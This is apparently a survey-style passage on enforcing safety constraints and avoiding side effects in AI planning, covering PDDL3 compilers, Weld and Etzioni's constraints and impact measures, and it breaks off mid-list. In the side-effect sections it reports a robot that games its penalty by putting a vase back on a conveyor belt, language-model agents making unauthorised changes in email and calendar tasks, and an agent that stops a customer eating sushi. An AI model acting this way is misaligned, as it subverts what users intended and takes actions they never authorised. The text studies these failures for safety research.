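The constraint that the thesis must have been on tape before it leaves the disk needs an automaton with three internal states. It starts in *waiting*. If it reads a planning state in which the thesis is not on the disk, it moves to *failed*. Otherwise, if the thesis is on tape, it moves to *backed-up*. It never leaves *failed* or *backed-up*, and every internal state except *failed* is accepting. A planner can track the automaton's internal state alongside the planning state and abandon any branch on which the automaton enters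 *failed*.

Ordinary predicates can represent the automaton, so the planner does not need to handle it separately. Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, add one atom to the domain for each automaton state. They also give every action extra effects that update these atoms, so that an atom is true after a series of actions exactly when the automaton could be in the corresponding state. The temporal formula then becomes an ordinary goal, that at least one atom for an accepting state is true at the end. Their automata are nondeterministic (the same input may allow several moves), so several of these atoms can be true at once.

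The translation is meant to allow heuristic search. The fastest classical planners decide where to search next using a heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. Once the temporal formula is part of the goal, the estimate covers it too. On sixteen problems in a robot domain, the heuristic planner FF solved thirteen of the translated versions, while TLPlan solved ten and ran out of memory on the rest. On the hardest problem that both solved, FF was about 160 times as fast as TLPlan, even counting the translation time. When Baier and McIlraith gave TLPlan hand-written advice for the same problem, FF was less than four times as fast. FF's plan was also much longer, with 32 actions to TLPlan's 14.

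The main drawback of automata is their size. An automaton for the formula ◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇pₙ needs 2ⁿ internal states, because it has to track which of the n conditions have already been met. Baier and McIlraith avoid this by building a small automaton for each condition and requiring all of them to accept. The same method works for a list of separate PDDL3 constraints, but a single formula that can't be split into separate conditions can still produce a very large automaton.

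Baier and McIlraith's *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* extends the method to formulas with quantifiers by giving the automaton parameters, so one automaton can stand for a family of objects. Other compilers move the automaton with separate synchronisation actions, which the planner must insert between the ordinary ones. This keeps each action description simple but makes plans longer.

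### Compiling a constraint away by regression

The five PDDL3 operators that take no numbers are simple enough to enforce without automata. Bonassi and colleagues' 2021 program, TCORE, rewrites the actions directly so that an action that would break a constraint is not applicable. To do this, it must determine, before an action is applied, whether a formula will be true afterwards.

Regression answers that question. The regression of φ through action a, written R(φ, a), is the weakest condition on the state before a that makes φ true after it. Bonassi and colleagues compute it by replacing every atom f in φ with

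Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)),

where Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true and Γ_¬f(a) the condition under which a makes f false. In words, f is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action does not make it false. For a plain STRIPS action, each Γ is simply true or false, depending on whether the atom is on the add list or the delete list.

Let φ be `exists(thesis)` ∨ `on-tape(thesis)`, and regress it through `delete(thesis)`:

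- The action never makes `exists(thesis)` true and always makes it false, so this atom becomes false ∨ (`exists(thesis)` ∧ ¬true), which is false.
- The action does not affect `on-tape(thesis)`, so this atom becomes false ∨ (`on-tape(thesis)` ∧ ¬false), which is `on-tape(thesis)`.

The result is false ∨ `on-tape(thesis)`, which simplifies to `on-tape(thesis)`. TCORE adds this to the precondition of `delete(thesis)`, which now requires both `exists(thesis)` and `on-tape(thesis)`. Regressing φ through `archive(thesis)` gives true, because the action always puts the thesis on tape, so `archive(thesis)` needs no new precondition.

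The compiled problem contains no constraint. The only applicable action in its initial state is `archive(thesis)`, and any classical planner will find the plan that archives first and then deletes. The rule that the marks must never be readable works the same way. Regressing ¬`readable(grades)` through `unprotect(grades)` gives false, so the agent can never apply that action, although it may still unprotect other files.

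Regression also handles conditional effects. Suppose an action `clean-up` removes the thesis from the disk if it is marked as old and leaves it alone otherwise. Then Γ_¬f for `exists(thesis)` is `old(thesis)`, and the regressed constraint is (`exists(thesis)` ∧ ¬`old(thesis)`) ∨ `on-tape(thesis)`. The agent may run the clean-up if the thesis is on the disk and not old, or if a copy is on tape.

### Remembering what has happened

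A planner can check an `always` constraint in each state separately, without any memory of other states. The other four operators refer to earlier or later states, so the compiled problem has to record some history. TCORE does this with monitoring atoms, which are absent from the original actions. The atom seen_ψ records that ψ has been true at some point, and hold_c records that constraint c is satisfied so far. In the table, c ▷ e means that the action has effect e if condition c is true just before it.

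| Constraint | Added precondition of action a | Added effects of action a | Added goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `always φ` | R(φ, a) | none | none |
| `at-most-once φ` | ¬(seen_φ ∧ ¬φ ∧ R(φ, a)) | R(φ, a) ▷ seen_φ | none |
| `sometime-before φ ψ` | R(φ, a) → seen_ψ | R(ψ, a) ▷ seen_ψ | none |
| `sometime φ` | none | R(φ, a) ▷ hold_c | hold_c |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | none | R(ψ, a) ▷ hold_c; R(φ, a) ∧ ¬R(ψ, a) ▷ ¬hold_c | hold_c |

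A `sometime-before` constraint can require that the thesis must have been on tape before it leaves the disk. Here φ is ¬`exists(thesis)` and ψ is `on-tape(thesis)`. Archiving the thesis makes ψ true, so `archive(thesis)` gains the effect seen_ψ. Deleting it makes φ true, so `delete(thesis)` gains the precondition seen_ψ. The planner checks preconditions before it applies effects, so a single action that moved the file from disk to tape would not be allowed. This matches the PDDL3 definition, which requires ψ to hold in a strictly earlier state. No action removes seen_ψ, so erasing the tape later does not affect the constraint.

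The earlier rule about protecting the marks is a `sometime-after` constraint. The atom hold_c is true at the start because the marks are protected. `unprotect(grades)` makes them readable and removes hold_c, and protecting them again restores it. The agent can expose the marks during the plan, but a plan that leaves them exposed does not reach the goal, because hold_c is now part of the goal.

Mantenoglou and colleagues developed two further compilers, published in November 2025, because TCORE has to instantiate every action before it can regress anything, which takes a lot of computation. In their example, an action that picks up a tower of two blocks has one instance for each ordered pair of blocks, or 249,500 instances for 500 blocks.

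Their first compiler, LiftedTCORE, regresses formulas through action descriptions that still contain variables. Regressing `exists(thesis)` through `delete(f)` gives `exists(thesis)` ∧ f ≠ `thesis`, since the thesis stays on the disk if a different file is deleted. The single description of `delete` therefore gets the precondition (`exists(thesis)` ∧ f ≠ `thesis`) ∨ `on-tape(thesis)`, regardless of the number of files.

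The second, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), uses no regression and detects violations one step late. For an `always` constraint, it adds φ itself to the precondition of every action, so the agent can enter a forbidden state but cannot act there. This alone would not protect the thesis, because the goal holds in the forbidden state and the plan could end there. LCC therefore requires every plan to end with an added action, *fin*, which also has φ as a precondition. After `delete(thesis)` alone, *fin* is not applicable, so the plan cannot be completed.

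### The correctness theorem

Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that a plan is valid for LiftedTCORE's compiled problem if and only if it is valid for the original problem with its constraints. The theorem for LCC is the same except that the compiled plan ends with *fin*.

The proof for LiftedTCORE relies mainly on two facts. First, regression is exact, so R(φ, a) is true in a state precisely when φ is true in the state that a leads to. Second, the added effects change only monitoring atoms, so every original atom has the same value at every step in both problems. If a plan breaks an `always` constraint, some action in it leads to a state where φ is false. The regressed formula was therefore false just before that action, so the action is not applicable in the compiled problem. (The compiler checks the initial state separately, because no action leads to it.) Conversely, if an added precondition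 blocks an action, taking that action in the original problem would have led to a state that breaks the constraint. The remaining operators need a similar argument about when their monitoring atoms are true.

Both directions matter to a user, because one guarantees that no forbidden plan gets through and the other that compilation removes no permitted plan. Bonassi and colleagues had stated a weaker result for TCORE, that the compiled problem has a solution if and only if the original one does. That result alone does not establish that the plan the planner returns satisfies the constraints, but the way TCORE builds its preconditions also supports the stronger conclusion. All these theorems relate one formal problem to another, so what they imply for a real machine depends on the domain model.

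### How well the compilers perform

Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems adapted from the 2006 competition. Together with the planner LAMA, it solved 311 of them within 30 minutes each. Baier and McIlraith's automaton compiler led to 235 solutions. OPTIC, the best of three planners that handle PDDL3 constraints inside their own search, solved 228. OPTIC solved 89 of 90 problems in the one domain where every constraint was of a kind that a planner can check immediately, but it performed poorly when constraints required the plan to visit some intermediate state. TCORE did worst in the domain about buying goods at markets, where it solved 22 of 98 problems, against 58 for the automaton compiler, because it did not finish instantiation on several of them.

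Mantenoglou and colleagues built a newer test set from the seven domains of the 2023 competition. They first found an optimal plan for a problem without constraints, then looked for constraints that this plan would violate, and kept the constrained problem only if its best plan was longer. In one domain, robots slide across a board until they hit a wall or another robot. Forbidding a robot to stop on the square below its target lengthened the shortest solution from two moves to four. Half of the 280 problems had constraints about named objects, and the other half had constraints with quantifiers.

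| Compiler | Problems solved, of 280 | Problems solved in the five domains where all four ran, of 200 | Average number of actions after compilation | Average number of effects after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 173 | 8 | 63–67 |
| TCORE | 245 | 173 | 21,000 | 95,000–96,000 |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 165 | 7 | 58–60 |
| LTL-C | 158 | 158 | not reported | not reported |

LTL-C, Baier and McIlraith's compiler for formulas with quantifiers, could not run on two of the seven domains because it does not support effects that apply to all objects at once. This accounts for most of its deficit. In the five domains where it ran, it was only 7 problems behind LiftedTCORE and 15 behind the other two.

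The compiled problems differ far more in size than in how many of them LAMA could solve. The largest problem TCORE produced had 411,000 actions and 1.8 million effects. TCORE took 4.5 to 6 seconds on average to compile a problem, while LCC took 0.003 seconds. But LAMA instantiates all actions before it starts searching, so it does the same work later when given the smaller problems. Planners that search without instantiating actions could benefit more from the smaller problems, but Mantenoglou and colleagues note that these planners so far have only limited support for the complex preconditions and conditional effects that the compilers produce.

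Checking constraints one step late can also make the planner search more states. In the quantum-circuit domain, LAMA examined an average of 408,214 states on LCC's version of the problems with quantifiers and 224 on LiftedTCORE's. LCC did better in a few domains, and its simpler formulas helped LAMA solve more problems overall. Of the 234 problems that LAMA solved with both compilers, it solved 161 faster with LiftedTCORE.

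TCORE still does clearly better than the other compilers when there are hundreds of constraints. On four domains from the 2021 test set, it led to 227 solved problems, compared with 161 for LTL-C, 49 for LCC and 39 for LiftedTCORE. A software incompatibility kept LCC and LiftedTCORE out of one domain, but that domain accounts for only 33 of TCORE's 227. A compiler that works on uninstantiated actions has to add a clause to `delete` for every constraint that deleting some file might affect, so hundreds of constraints make the precondition very large. TCORE has a separate `delete` for each file and adds only the clauses that concern that file. LAMA often ran out of memory on the LCC and LiftedTCORE versions before it started searching. A safety specification for a real system could easily have hundreds of rules, so this case may be the more relevant one.

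### When a violation can no longer be avoided

Preconditions from regression cover only the next action, so they keep a plan valid but don't stop the planner from wasting time on dead ends. Suppose archiving a file uses up a blank tape and only one is left. If the planner tries archiving some holiday photos, the resulting state satisfies every constraint, since the thesis is still on the disk. But the thesis can no longer leave the disk without breaking the rule, and the planner may try every possible rearrangement of the other files before it gives up on this branch.

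In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study this problem for the simplest kind of constraint, a condition that must be false throughout the plan. In their first technique, the planner learns during the search which states necessarily lead to the forbidden condition, so that it can recognise similar dead ends later. The second uses abstractions, simplified versions of the problem that treat many states as one. If an abstraction allows everything the real problem allows and still has no route to the goal that avoids the condition, the real problem has none either.

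If an agent finishes planning before it acts, discovering a constraint violation late wastes only computing time, but an agent that starts acting on a partial plan could use up the last tape before it discovers the violation.

### Objects that appear during the search

All the compilers so far start from a fixed list of objects, which robots often lack. To pick up a cup, a robot needs an arm position, a grip and a path through the air, each chosen from infinitely many possibilities. Planners for task and motion planning, which combines the choice of actions with the choice of movements, therefore generate these objects as needed. In the PDDLStream system, programs called streams produce candidate grips and paths during the search. The planner first drafts a plan with placeholders, then runs the streams to fill them in, and drafts a new plan if the streams fail.

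*When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) explains that this breaks the existing compilers in different ways. TCORE needs the full list of objects before it starts. LiftedTCORE needs tests such as f ≠ `thesis`, which PDDLStream does not support. LCC's extra action, like the synchronisation actions of some automaton compilers, interferes with the cycle of drafting and filling in.

Their own compiler, published in August 2026, combines automata with regression. It builds an automaton for each LTLf constraint and regresses the automaton's transition conditions through each action description. Each action then updates the automaton through its effects, so the plan needs no extra steps. Instead of equality tests, the compiler uses an identity predicate for each object that a constraint names, such as `Is-red`, which is true only of the red block. The predicate is false for any object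 that a stream produces after compilation, so the test gives the right answer for new objects too.

The planner handles violations with a single atom called *Valid*, which is true at the start and part of the goal. No action can add it. An action that breaks a constraint beyond repair remains applicable but deletes *Valid*, so the goal can no longer be reached. Common heuristics estimate a state's distance to the goal by ignoring anything later actions would delete. Because no action can restore *Valid*, they give a state without it an infinite distance, and the planner discards that state before computing grips and paths.

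TCORE puts the same information into preconditions, and Zaman and Neary also tested this encoding. The two encodings accept the same plans. But the negated conditions are long combinations of "and" and "or", which a standard planner splits into separate copies of the action. With m constraints and up to d alternatives in each, this can produce dᵐ copies. In one of the three robot environments, the version with preconditions ran out of memory at 15 constraints, before planning began. The version with *Valid* added only 30 to 80 milliseconds of compilation time per constraint.

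The guarantee covers only constraints that name objects existing when the compiler runs and that use task-level predicates, not the geometric facts that streams supply. The method therefore cannot handle a rule about every object, including those generated later during search. In one of the test problems, a block must never be in a danger region on the table. The constraint forbids the atom `InDanger(white)`, but whether the block's actual path stays out of the region depends on how the modeller has connected that atom to the choice of route.

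### Checking the finished plan

A planner may have bugs even if its algorithm has been proved correct. A plan validator guards against them by checking the finished plan against the original problem. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's precondition, applies the action, and records the resulting state. It then tests the goal and the constraints on the recorded states. This is far easier than finding the plan, because the validator examines only one trajectory. It can therefore be a short program that shares no code with the planner.

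Zaman and Neary ran seven compilers on 30 standard planning problems without streams. To check the results, they replayed every plan against the original task and formulas, without using the atoms that the compilers had added. Of the 210 runs, 179 produced a plan, and all of these plans passed. The other 31 ran out of time or memory.

A validator can catch a plan that breaks a constraint, but it cannot detect that the compiler has wrongly excluded a permitted plan. For example, a compiler that used Gerevini and Long's slightly too strict formula for `at-most-once` would return only plans that pass validation, but it would sometimes report that a solvable problem has no solution. For safety, wrongly excluding a plan is less harmful than allowing one that breaks a constraint. The validator also uses the same domain model as the planner, so if the model omits an effect, both will miss it.

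### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Constraints do not move planning into a harder complexity class when every action has a single predictable outcome. Deciding whether a classical problem with instantiated actions has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Adding an LTLf goal leaves it PSPACE-complete. The automaton for the formula may be exponentially large, but a planner can compute its transitions as needed instead of building the whole automaton. It only has to store the current planning state and the current automaton state, which takes polynomial memory.

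When actions can have several possible outcomes, a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, and the planner has to find a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation that may arise. For example, if archiving sometimes fails without warning but the agent can see afterwards whether the copy exists, the policy should be to repeat the archiving until it does and only then delete the file. Finding a policy for an ordinary goal is already EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the domain. With an LTLf goal, it is still exponential in the size of the domain but doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

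The extra exponential comes from having to make the automaton deterministic. For example, a nondeterministic automaton can check that p is true exactly k steps before the plan ends with k + 2 internal states. When it reads a state where p is true, it may guess that exactly k steps remain and then count them. In a deterministic domain, the planner chooses the whole plan, so it can choose one that makes the guess correct. If chance affects how long the plan will take, a guess that is right for one outcome may be wrong for another. The automaton then has to be deterministic and record whether p was true in each of the last k + 1 states, which takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ internal states. Translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can already increase the size exponentially, so the two steps together make the growth doubly exponential.

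Typical safety conditions are far easier to handle. The automaton for an `always` constraint has two internal states, the one for `sometime-before` has three, and a compiler can track any number of them separately. Mantenoglou and colleagues show that LCC's running time grows only linearly with the number of actions and constraints, and LiftedTCORE's is polynomial as long as quantifiers are not deeply nested. Formulas that refer only to the past, such as "whenever the agent deletes a file, it has archived it before", can also be compiled to polynomial size, even when actions have several possible outcomes. For rules of this kind, most of the computing time goes into solving the planning problem itself.

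## Constraints against disturbing what the goal does not mention

An `always` constraint applies to every state, including the initial one. People often want a constraint that depends on the initial state instead, so that the agent leaves things as it found them unless the task requires a change. Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints of this kind, `dont-disturb` and `restore`. They were trying to capture part of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people by acting or by failing to act.

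### Forbidding new damage only

`dont-disturb(C)` takes a logical sentence C about a single state. If C contains variables, the constraint covers every way of replacing them with objects. Writing Cθ for C after one such replacement, a trajectory S₀, …, Sₙ satisfies the constraint if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n,

if S₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Sⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The backup rule becomes `dont-disturb(exists(f) ∨ on-tape(f))`. The `always` version rules out every plan if the list includes a file that somebody has already deleted without a backup. If `notes` is such a file, the `dont-disturb` version places no constraint on it and still protects the rest.

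If the initial state is fully known, a program can translate `dont-disturb` into PDDL3 by writing an `always` constraint for each instance of C that is true at the start. The compilers described earlier can then enforce these constraints.

`dont-disturb` constraints also never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all, though they can still make the goal unreachable. `always` constraints can contradict each other, as `always(readable(grades))` and `always(¬readable(grades))` do, and when they use full first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them is consistent. Together, `dont-disturb(P(x))` and `dont-disturb(¬P(x))` forbid any change to P. Weld and Etzioni write this pair as a single constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x), but by their definition that constraint forbids nothing, since a contradiction is not true at the start.

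Because the definition refers to S₀, the constraint covers only files that were on disk or tape at the start. An agent may therefore create a temporary file and delete it again. The constraint also would not cover a chapter that the user saves after the agent has started work. A user cannot save files midway in a closed domain, but this is common on a real computer.

### Four responses to a threat

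Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards from the goal, adding actions that achieve what is still missing. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Removing `exists(thesis)`, for example, breaks the backup rule if the thesis is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

- It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true in the initial state. `notes` is already gone, so an action that clears it away does no new damage. The thesis still exists, so this response is not available for `delete(thesis)`.
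- It can confront the threat if the effect is conditional, by making sure that the condition is false when the agent acts. The earlier `clean-up` action removes the thesis only if it is marked as old, so the planner can add the subgoal that it not be marked as old. `delete(thesis)` has no such condition.
- It can evade the threat by making another part of the constraint true. Here, the planner adds the subgoal `on-tape(thesis)`, which leads it to archive the thesis before deleting it.
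- It can refuse to add the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

For `delete(thesis)`, the planner can only evade or refuse, and on a machine without a tape drive it has to refuse. The comparison takes little computation, since its running time grows with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

The compilers that use regression get the same result with a single formula. For `clean-up`, the added precondition was (`exists(thesis)` ∧ ¬`old(thesis)`) ∨ `on-tape(thesis)`. The first alternative amounts to confronting the threat, and the second to evading it.

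Weld and Etzioni's form of disavowal is too lenient. Suppose the domain also has an action that erases a tape, and the goal is for the thesis to be off the disk and the tape to be blank. The planner archives the thesis, deletes it from the disk and considers erasing the tape. Erasing makes `on-tape(thesis)` false, but it was also false at the start, so the planner may disavow the effect and destroy the last copy. The formal definition rules this plan out, because the thesis existed in S₀ and no copy exists at the end. A correct test would be whether the whole condition was already false at the start.

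### Cleaning up, and what takes priority

`dont-disturb` is too strict for a phone that the agent has to pick up or a file that it has to decompress in order to search it. For these cases, Weld and Etzioni define `restore(C)`, which looks only at the last state. A plan satisfies it with respect to a goal G if, for every θ,

if S₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Sₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

`restore` requires whatever was true at the start to be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. The plan that unprotects the exam marks, prints them and protects them again satisfies `restore(¬readable(grades))` but violates `dont-disturb(¬readable(grades))`, because the marks are readable in between.

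Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the goal and the goal above `restore`. If the only way to free disk space is to delete valuable files that have no backup, the agent should refuse the order. If the only way to carry out an order leaves one file decompressed, the agent should go ahead. Unlike a PDDL3 preference, this ranking needs no penalty, so a higher archiving cost cannot reverse it.

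The planner first finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. It drops any clean-up goal that it cannot achieve. This permits more messes than the formal definition, which allows one only if the goal directly contradicts C. The procedure can also miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one leaves a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase and never reconsider. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they tried, and they point out that most actions in kitchens and software are reversible.

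Some permitted changes cannot be reversed. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, and Weld and Etzioni say the question is how many. They suggest a further constraint that would minimize consumption, but note that a planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that consumes the least.

### Three ways to measure side effects

With `dont-disturb` and `restore`, a person still has to name each condition to protect. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that requirement in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They define a side effect as any state change that a plan causes and the goal does not explicitly specify. Forbidding all side effects would make most goals unreachable, so their planner minimises them instead, using one of three measures.

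The simplest measure counts changed atoms. An atom f is a side effect if it is true at the end but was neither true at the start nor part of the goal. Its negation, ¬f, is a side effect if f was true at the start and is false at the end. This measure treats all changes as equally bad.

The other two measures count only changes that get in somebody's way. Each agent i in a shared environment has its own set of actions. A plan has a goal side effect on agent i if that agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but cannot reach it from the state in which the plan ends. The planner receives a list H of pairs, each consisting of an agent and a goal it might have, with a weight w for each pair. It then minimises

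Σ w(goal, i) · [agent i can no longer reach the goal],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If the weights are the probabilities that a given agent will pursue a given goal next, the best plan is the one most likely to leave the next agent unobstructed. The weights can also express how important it is to keep an option open, even if nobody is expected to use it.

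A plan has a policy side effect when it stops another agent's existing policy from reaching its goal, even if the agent could still reach that goal another way. Avoiding these side effects saves other agents from having to replan. A plan that makes a goal unreachable also breaks every policy for reaching it.

### The truck that leaks oil

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the measures with a robot truck that has to drive across a grid to a factory. The truck leaks oil in every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three places, so with weights of 1 the plan scores 3 for blocked goals.

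The truck can also clean up to three cells as it goes. Under one plan that does this, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, so only the wood is out of reach and the score is 1. But the raccoon has to change its planned route, so the truck's plan breaks two of the animals' three existing plans.

Minimizing the number of changed atoms did not help the animals in the experiments. An ordinary plan changed 17 atoms that the goal did not mention, and the plan with the fewest changes changed 13, but both blocked all three of the animals' goals. The planner that protected existing plans found a solution that broke only one of them, so that solution could block at most one goal.

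To compute these plans, Klassen and colleagues compile each measure into action costs. After reaching the goal, the compiled plan must include a check action for every atom, which costs 0 if the atom is unchanged and 1 if it has changed, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest changes. To measure blocked goals, the compiled problem saves a copy of the final state, lets each agent try to reach its goal from there, and resets the state after each attempt. For existing plans, regression gives the conditions under which some remaining part of the plan would still work.

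They tested the three measures on the truck problem and on nine problems adapted from competition domains about flying passengers, painting floors and storing crates. The table gives the totals.

| What the planner minimised | Changed atoms | Existing plans broken, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 | Planning time per problem (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan cost | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 |
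| Changed atoms | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6.2–20.2 |
| Broken plans | not reported | 11 | not reported | 4.9–10.4 |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 14.1–97.2 |

The evidence on blocked goals is limited because ordinary plans blocked none of the listed goals in seven of the ten problems. Improving one measure can also worsen another. In one of the floor-painting problems, minimising the number of changed atoms reduced it from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

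All three methods were slow on problems with many objects. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, compilation time rose from 0.9 seconds to about 50 seconds. The methods also look only one goal ahead, and they assume that other agents wait until the planning agent has finished.

Counting changes gives the wrong answer on the thesis example. (The definition only allows goals that make atoms true, but it extends naturally to a goal that makes one false.) Deleting the thesis straight away changes only `exists(thesis)`, as the goal requires, so it has no side effects. Archiving it first also makes `on-tape(thesis)` true, which counts as a side effect. A planner that minimises changes therefore destroys the only copy. The measure based on goals gives the right answer if H includes the user's possible goal of having the thesis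 on tape. That goal is reachable at the start, unreachable if the agent deletes the thesis without archiving it, and already achieved if the agent archives it first.

### Weighing disruption against cost

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, return to counting changes but combine the count with the cost of the plan. They define disruption as the number of atoms whose truth value differs between the initial and final states, and minimise the action costs plus ω times the disruption. In their example, a truck can deliver two packages in either order with the same number of actions. One order leaves the truck at its depot and has a disruption of 4, while the other leaves it elsewhere and has a disruption of 6.

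They offer two compilations. The "lazy" one checks every atom at the end, much as Klassen and colleagues do, and measures disruption exactly. The "eager" one adds ω to an action's cost for each atom the action sets to a non-initial value. It needs no extra actions, but it may count the same change twice and still counts changes that the plan later reverses.

| | Ordinary planning | Eager (ω = 1) | Lazy (ω = 1) |
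|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 1,847 | 948 | 893 | 123 |
| Plans with less disruption than the ordinary plan | – | 120 of 867 | 43 of 123 |
| Plans with more disruption than the ordinary plan | – | 11 of 867 | 0 of 123 |

The lazy version also encourages cleaning up, which lowers the total, as with a soft form of `restore`. Under the eager version, the total already includes the mess and cleaning up does not reduce it. The eager version is therefore more like a soft `dont-disturb`, and a poor choice for an agent that has to open doors and ought to close them again.

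In most of the problems, the lowest-cost plan was already among the least disruptive. This may reflect how people write benchmark domains. Klassen and colleagues observe that a domain designed for one task often lacks the symbols to represent most side effects. Where the lowest-cost plan was not among the least disruptive, the trade-off could be favourable. In one satellite problem, raising the plan's cost from 9 to 12 reduced the disruption from 8 to 3.

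### A change the user wanted but did not state

People often ask for something because of its consequences, which they leave unstated. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to the end and break it. The robot is also penalized for side effects, which are measured by comparing the actual state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken in that case, so keeping it intact counts as a side effect, and the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains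 that the purpose of the task was to keep the vase intact, but the robot was rewarded only for removing it from the belt.

A planner cannot undo the goal itself in this way, because the goal has to hold in the last state, but it can undo the goal's consequences. Suppose a full disk has stopped the nightly backups, and the user asks the agent to delete some old logs so that the backups will resume. The goal mentions only the logs, so if the model includes the atom `backups-running`, its change from false to true counts as a side effect. A planner that minimises changed atoms will add a step that pauses the backups again, since ordinary actions have zero cost in Klassen and colleagues' compilation.

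However, an agent should undo some of its changes. If it goes shopping, for example, it should close the front door behind it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish changes that were only a means to the goal, such as the open door, from changes that follow from achieving it, such as the intact vase. An agent should reverse the first kind and keep the second, but a goal does not specify which changes belong to which kind. With `restore`, the person who writes the constraints decides.

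An agent could also ask the user before changing something the request does not mention. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. It used 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and listed the changes the user had authorised for each. The models made a change outside the list in 15.2% of runs overall, and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question first. On clear requests, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal still included an unauthorised change. A policy of seeking confirmation reduced violations by 52–71% in the three models tested, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points.

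People do not fully agree on what a request authorises. Three annotators checked a sample of changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority matched the benchmark on 72 of them. On other changes they reached no majority.

### A harm that consists in leaving things alone

An agent that does nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint and has no side effects on any of the three measures. That is the right result for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. `dont-disturb` also permits any harm that was already present, so if the exam marks are readable when the agent starts, it need not protect them.

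Some formal principles of machine ethics have the same gap. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines a do-no-harm principle under which a plan is permissible if it causes none of the bad facts that hold at the end. The principle therefore permits a plan in which the robot watches a preventable accident without intervening. The paper's utilitarian principle does not, because it requires the plan to end in one of the best reachable states. However, someone must then rank all the reachable states.

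Weld and Etzioni considered making agents "vigilant", so that they would also prevent others from causing harm. The constraints could take an extra argument naming the agents they apply to, such as `self`, `Sam` or `everyone`. They saw several problems with this. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away something they need, or start tidying before they have finished. They expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also neglect useful work because it is constantly checking for danger.

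Minimising changes can have the unintended effect of making an agent prevent changes from other sources. This cannot happen in a closed domain, where the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the initial state reachable takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

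A specific duty, such as `(sometime (on-tape thesis))`, is easier to express than the general measures, but it requires somebody to think of it in advance, which the general measures were meant to avoid.

### A change the model has no predicate for

If the model has no predicate for a broken vase, a plan that breaks a vase has no side effects under any of the measures, a limit that Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier example of an agent that archives a file with a stolen password is similar, since the only effect in the model is `on-tape(f)`.

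Even when a model represents a change, the number of atoms affected depends on how the modeller describes the world. Deleting a file may change four atoms if the modeller describes it by its name, size, owner and date, but only one if the modeller uses just `exists(f)`. A penalty that counts changed atoms would then be four times as large for the same deletion in the first model.

Planning models rarely have predicates for what people believe. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, tested side effects on people's beliefs in a simulated kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. A robot taking the shortest route knocked the sign over, and a person who could not see that the floor was wet then slipped, which carried a penalty of 10 points. A robot that considered the person's interests but assumed the person could see everything also knocked the sign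 over. Only a robot that accounted for what the person could not see took a longer route, which lost it 2 points.

If the model had a predicate for whether the sign is standing, a planner could count the sign's fall as a changed atom. The measure based on goals would still miss the harm, because the person can physically reach the fridge with or without a sign. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that models learned from data could have much larger vocabularies than hand-written ones, which would let planners detect more of these changes.

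## Why stated constraints hold in a closed domain

A planner checks a constraint against the states its model predicts, but the user cares about the states that the real disk and tape pass through. In a closed domain, the predicted and real states agree. The argument for this has six premises. In them, an atom is "relevant" if it appears in the constraint, in the precondition of one of the plan's actions, or in the condition of a conditional effect.

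1. The model's initial state is correct about every relevant atom.
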